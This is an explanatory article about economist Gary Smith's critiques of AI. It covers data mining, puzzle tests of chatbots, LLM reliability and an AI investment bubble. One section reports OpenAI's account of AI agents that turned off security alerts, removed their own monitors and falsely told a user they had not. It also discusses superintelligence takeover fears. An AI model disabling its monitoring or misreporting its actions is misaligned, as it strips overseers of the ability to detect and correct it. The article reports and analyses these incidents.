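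That lesson is awkward for Smith, whose remedy is to rely more on human judgement. Suppose an expert looks at the 4,950 pairs before any testing and picks the 100 most plausible, which happen to include 8 of the 10 real relationships. A 5% test would then produce about 5 false finds and the 8 real ones, so more than 60% of the finds would be real. But an expert who picks no better than chance would leave the share of real finds at 4%, and would probably have a convincing story for each false one. Anyone can reject the weather in Curtin, but clever ticker symbols are much harder to judge, and Smith himself may have been too easily persuaded by them.

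In *Distrust* (2023), which he wrote alone, Smith argues that scientists' own inventions have helped to undermine public trust in them: the internet spreads disinformation, tests of statistical significance tempt researchers to rework their data until they get a significant result, and powerful computers make data mining easy. The year before, he had made fun of such research with a study of Donald Trump's tweets (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). Trump's use of the word "ever" was correlated with the temperature in Moscow four days later, and his use of "democrat" with random numbers that Smith had generated.

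### Fears of superintelligence

Smith has made much the same argument about the dangers of AI since 2018. Claremont McKenna College's *The AI Delusion* (2018), the notice for a talk he gave that September, mentions the fear that super-intelligent machines will enslave or eliminate humans to protect themselves. Smith replied that the real danger is "that we think computers are smarter than us" and so trust them with important decisions. Some AI researchers shared this view. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, had already argued that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individual people but not humanity.

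People who worry about superintelligence do not usually think that a machine must be malicious, or understand anything in the human sense, to be dangerous. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares humanity to a colony of ants in the way of a new suburb. The builders have nothing against ants, but they have bulldozers and different goals. On this view, the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, not on whether it knows what words mean.

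OpenAI published a small but useful test of the two views in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports the company's account of two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, that had weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving. On 3 October, one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing some software. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitor to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching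 software with the monitoring switched off.

Smith could fairly see these as cases of misplaced trust, since people had given the agents enough access to switch off their own monitoring. Reading an instruction about chat messages as permission to silence security alerts is also the kind of mistake he would expect from a computer. The incidents are not evidence of a plan to escape human control. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents went too far in trying to finish their tasks, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

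They are still a problem for Smith's account of where the danger lies. In his examples from 2018, a computer makes a poor recommendation and a person foolishly follows it, so the person can avoid the harm by being more sceptical. Here the agents acted by themselves and made it harder for people to notice that anything was wrong. They needed enough skill to find and change the monitoring code, but whether they understood what a monitor is makes no practical difference. More scepticism would have helped when people were deciding how much access to give the agents. After that, safety depended on controls that the agents could not remove, and OpenAI says it is now trying to make its monitoring harder to disable.

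## Writing on chatbots and the AI boom

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Smith's main target became large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and usually get further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. He has since written dozens of articles about them, many for Mind Matters News, the website of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which lists him as a senior fellow.

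The centre is part of the Discovery Institute, a think tank known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Its appeals for donations, which appear under Smith's articles, refer to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that people are different in kind from animals and machines. The institute connects the two ideas in its notes to *The Evaporating Promise of AGI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, where it lists "the things that make us uniquely human" among the concepts central to intelligent design.

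The centre's director is Robert J. Marks, a professor of computer engineering. Marks admired *The AI Delusion*, visited Smith in California and has interviewed him many times. Smith's biographies do not say when he became a senior fellow, but Marks introduced him as one in a January 2025 interview for Mind Matters, *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*. Smith agreed with Marks that computers would never be creative, but turned at once to "more prosaic things", such as predicting a stock price or someone's job performance. He said that LLMs "as currently structured" could not do them reliably. Smith's published arguments are statistical and economic, and do not depend on the institute's views about human origins.

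Smith has written several articles with Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant who formerly taught at the National University of Singapore and has written a book on technology bubbles. In *The Promise of Artificial General Intelligence is Evaporating* (Mind Matters, 2024), they argued that companies' spending on AI was disappointing and far below the revenue behind the dot-com boom. They did not expect training models on more text to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. As Smith explained to Marks, a student who has read one introductory physics textbook learns little from the second and almost nothing from the tenth, and memorizing the formulas is not the same as understanding physics.

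This is a good argument against relying on text alone. But students also learn by solving problems, and by late 2024 developers were training models in a similar way, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

Smith and Funk also warned that models would get worse as they trained on false text written by other models. Smith's favourite example is the question of how many bears the Russians have sent into space. The answer is none, but in 2024 Microsoft's Copilot answered 49 and named some of them. Three of its four references were discussions of ChatGPT making the same mistake, two of them written by Smith. Falsehoods can clearly spread from one model to another, but training was probably not the cause in this case. Since Copilot gave references, it more likely searched the web and misread the results.

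### Puzzles with obvious answers

Smith often tests an LLM by taking a well-known puzzle and changing it until the answer is obvious. The original puzzle probably appears many times in the model's training data. If the model answers the changed version with the solution to the original, Smith concludes that it is repeating text without understanding the question.

In June 2024 Smith gave three chatbots a simplified version of a puzzle about finding the one odd coin in a set with as few weighings as possible on a balance scale. His version had only two coins, one slightly heavier than the other, so one weighing is enough. According to his account in Mind Matters, ChatGPT 3.5 put one coin on each side and said that if the scale balanced, the heavier coin must be "the third coin". It then suggested a second weighing that required dividing a group of one coin into two. Copilot also referred to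 a third coin and concluded that he needed two weighings. Google's Gemini correctly answered that one weighing was enough, but it put both coins on one side of the scale and an object of known weight on the other, which would not show which coin was heavier. ChatGPT 3.5 was an old model by then, but Copilot used the newer GPT-4 and did no better.

In early 2025, Smith told OpenAI's o1, Copilot, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek that he had invented a new version of tic-tac-toe in which the grid is rotated 90 degrees before play, as Gelman (2025) relates in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*. The rotation changes nothing, because an empty grid looks the same after a quarter turn. When Smith asked which rotation would be harder for expert players, o1 recommended turning the grid to the left, to disrupt their "ingrained patterns".

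Smith repeated the test in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that using the model was like talking to "a PhD-level expert" on any topic. In Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025), Smith asked GPT-5 whether rotating the board would make the game harder for people. It answered that it would, because players are used to seeing the board upright. He then asked it to rank three rotations by how confusing they would be. It ranked 90 degrees to the right first, 90 degrees to the left second and 180 degrees last, giving reasons based on reading direction.

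Smith later wrote that a model with any understanding would have known that the rotations don't affect the appearance or play of the game. But GPT-5's replies had twice described the game as mathematically the same. The mistake was about the appearance, and Smith's request for a ranking encouraged it, though a careful expert would still have told him there was nothing to rank.

Smith describes two other GPT-5 prompts in *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (Mind Matters, 2025). He asked for a picture of a possum with five body parts labelled, and GPT-5 got four labels wrong. He also asked whether someone borrowing $24,000 for a car should take a one-year loan at 10% or a 20-year loan at 1%. GPT-5 preferred the one-year loan because the total interest was lower.

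The loan question is the most useful of the three because people ask chatbots for financial advice. The one-year loan costs about $1,320 in interest and the 20-year loan about $2,490, so GPT-5 was right about the totals. But a payment 15 years from now is much less of a burden than a payment next month. If the borrower can earn 4% a year on savings, the payments on the 20-year loan are worth about $18,200 in today's money, compared with about $24,800 for the one-year loan. Smith calculated that the long loan is better for anyone who can earn more than 0.48%.

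### What a few prompts can show

Smith denied that he had picked out the worst answers. He gave GPT-5 three prompts and reported all three. But he chose prompts that he expected to cause trouble, and was "not at all surprised" when they did. Three failures on prompts drawn at random from everything people ask would suggest a very unreliable model, because even a model that fails 37% of the time would fail all three only about 5% of the time. Smith's prompts can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, since an experienced tester of chatbots chose them, but the failures are enough to refute Altman's claim about expertise on any topic.

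In January 2026, Smith gave the possum prompt to Gemini 3. He reports in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026) that the model labelled the parts correctly on two consecutive days, although the second picture had six labels instead of five. It then failed when he asked for six labels, and again with a kangaroo and a rabbit. Smith suspected that Google's staff had seen his possum example and trained Gemini to get it right. But when he tried the original prompt twice more, the labels were wrong both times.

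Smith wrote that he had changed his mind about what the experiment showed. An LLM's answers are partly random, which makes it hard to test and to rely on. His first explanation, a theory about Google's staff, was unnecessary because a model that labels a possum correctly half the time will get its first two attempts right one time in four. He has spent much of his career warning against this kind of mistake. The same problem affects his failed prompts, most of which he reported after a single attempt. He could get much better evidence by fixing a list of altered puzzles in advance, giving each to a model many times, and giving the same list to people.

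Some later models have passed tests of this kind. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who often discusses Smith's articles on his blog, discussed them again in *Retroactively Validated Hype* (Gelman, 2026). One reader reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that a single rotation before play leaves tic-tac-toe unchanged. Another said that GPT-5.2 Thinking immediately solved a similar puzzle, in which chess bishops and knights swap both their starting squares and their moves. A third found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed the chess puzzle and the slower "thinking" version identified the mistake. These are also single attempts, and the answers may have been available to the models online.

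Gelman thinks companies often claim an ability their models lack, and then the next year's models have it or something close to it. He also thinks developers who see one of Smith's examples try to improve the model generally, not just correct that one answer. If so, Smith's tests can be fair when he publishes them and out of date a year later.

### Following instructions and judging probabilities

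Smith does not think corrections make a model intelligent. On Pomona College's podcast in April 2025, he compared post-training, in which people grade a model's answers so that developers can improve it, to John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. The answers may be perfect, but the person does not understand them. Smith sees no more intelligence in following instructions than in a calculator finding the square root of 75. He does think it can be useful, and he considers post-training by experts more promising than adding more text.

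Whether to call this intelligence is partly a matter of definition. But Smith also makes the practical claim that a model will fail in new situations because its trainers cannot anticipate all of them. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he likened LLMs to Nigel Richards, who won French-language Scrabble championships without knowing what the words meant. This comparison makes it harder to argue that models will fail because they lack understanding, since Richards beat people who understood French.

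Smith's best example of a new situation is a lawyer whose client is on trial for murder. At the last moment, the prosecutor offers ten years in exchange for a guilty plea. If a conviction at trial would mean 30 years and the client cares only about the expected number of years in prison, the deal is worth taking when the chance of conviction is more than one in three. The arithmetic is easy, but the lawyer has to estimate that chance from the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's ability and their own, and how well the client would testify. Smith calls this estimate a subjective probability and thinks no LLM could produce a good one, because the case is not in its training data.

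Smith is right that past cases alone are not enough. But a lawyer can give a model the facts of the case, and past cases also matter more than he and his guest, the former Google engineer Mikey Dickerson, allowed. Dickerson said that an asylum applicant has no use for the average approval rate. By Smith's own reasoning about regression to the mean, the lawyer should start from that average and move away from it only as far as reliable information about the case allows. Smith offers no test of whether models can do this. Researchers could run one by asking lawyers and LLMs for probabilities in several hundred cases, then checking whether outcomes rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time.

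### Results in 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody could have trained a model to follow instructions for proving it, because nobody knew how. The proof is very hard to reconcile with Smith's view, in the January 2025 interview, that an LLM repeats what it has found on the internet and often gives silly answers to anything else.

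It is weaker evidence about the decisions that worry Smith most. Alpöge guided the early work. A computer could also check every step of the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's judgement about whether it was correct, but there is no such check on advice about a plea deal.

The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Smith had said on the Pomona podcast that jobs requiring common sense and critical thinking were "pretty much safe" for the foreseeable future. His claim now looks too confident, although the best agent still fell short of the professional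 on more than half the projects.

Smith's criticism finds further support in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This is close to Smith's complaint that LLMs cannot tell good answers from bad ones. But the models were not producing nonsense, since Epoch's average grade for GPT-6.2 Astra was 65% of its standard, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

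Smith's overall view had not softened by June 2026. In *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (Mind Matters, 2026), he wrote that LLMs had "chalked up few successes and lots of collateral damage", including scams, disinformation and harm to education. He also objected to the opportunity cost, since the hundreds of thousands of talented people working on LLMs could have done other work, such as designing cheaper housing. His claim of "few successes" was already hard to defend in June, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five months later.

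His doubts about productivity have held up better. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The models had improved a great deal, so better models do not quickly produce higher profits. The figure does not show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one.

### A bubble in AI companies

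Smith thinks investors have paid far more for AI companies than their future profits can justify. On the Pomona podcast, he pointed out that OpenAI had lost about $5 billion the year before, yet investors had valued it at $157 billion and it was seeking money at a valuation of $340 billion. He thought buyers were hoping to sell to a "greater fool" at a higher price. He compared AI to railroads, bicycles and radio, which were great inventions that also produced bubbles.

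Smith's formula for the value of a house shows how much profit investors were expecting. If they require a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, a company worth $340 billion has to make 5% of that, or $17 billion, in the next year. If profits start only in the tenth year, they have to start at about $40 billion, or more if the company loses money until then.

OpenAI's sales and losses have both since grown faster than Smith expected. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. A profit of $17 billion would be about a third of that, a high but not absurd margin. However, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter.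 OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and lost about twice as much in three months as Smith had given for a whole year.

Some of the industry's revenue may not last either. LLM providers charge businesses by the token, a word or piece of a word, and in his June article Smith describes how Meta and other companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Employees responded by pasting in enormous documents and requesting code for imaginary projects. One person at Meta used 281 billion tokens in a month, about 5,600 times as many as an average developer. Smith saw this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Token sales therefore overstate how much useful work customers are getting. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that many customers have since limited their spending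 or switched to cheaper Chinese models for some of their work.

Smith does not claim to know when the boom will end. By his own account, he told a conference in March 2000 that the dot-com boom was a bubble and would end badly, which it did, but he missed the housing bubble six years later.

More economists now share his concern about AI. Landymore quotes Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying "It's already a bubble." In a conversation published by Krugman (2026) as *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even transform it. Paul Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain". Prices have since risen far beyond those that alarmed Smith in 2025. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, valued it at $1.5 trillion. With the same required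 return and growth rate as before, justifying that price would require a profit of $75 billion in the next year.
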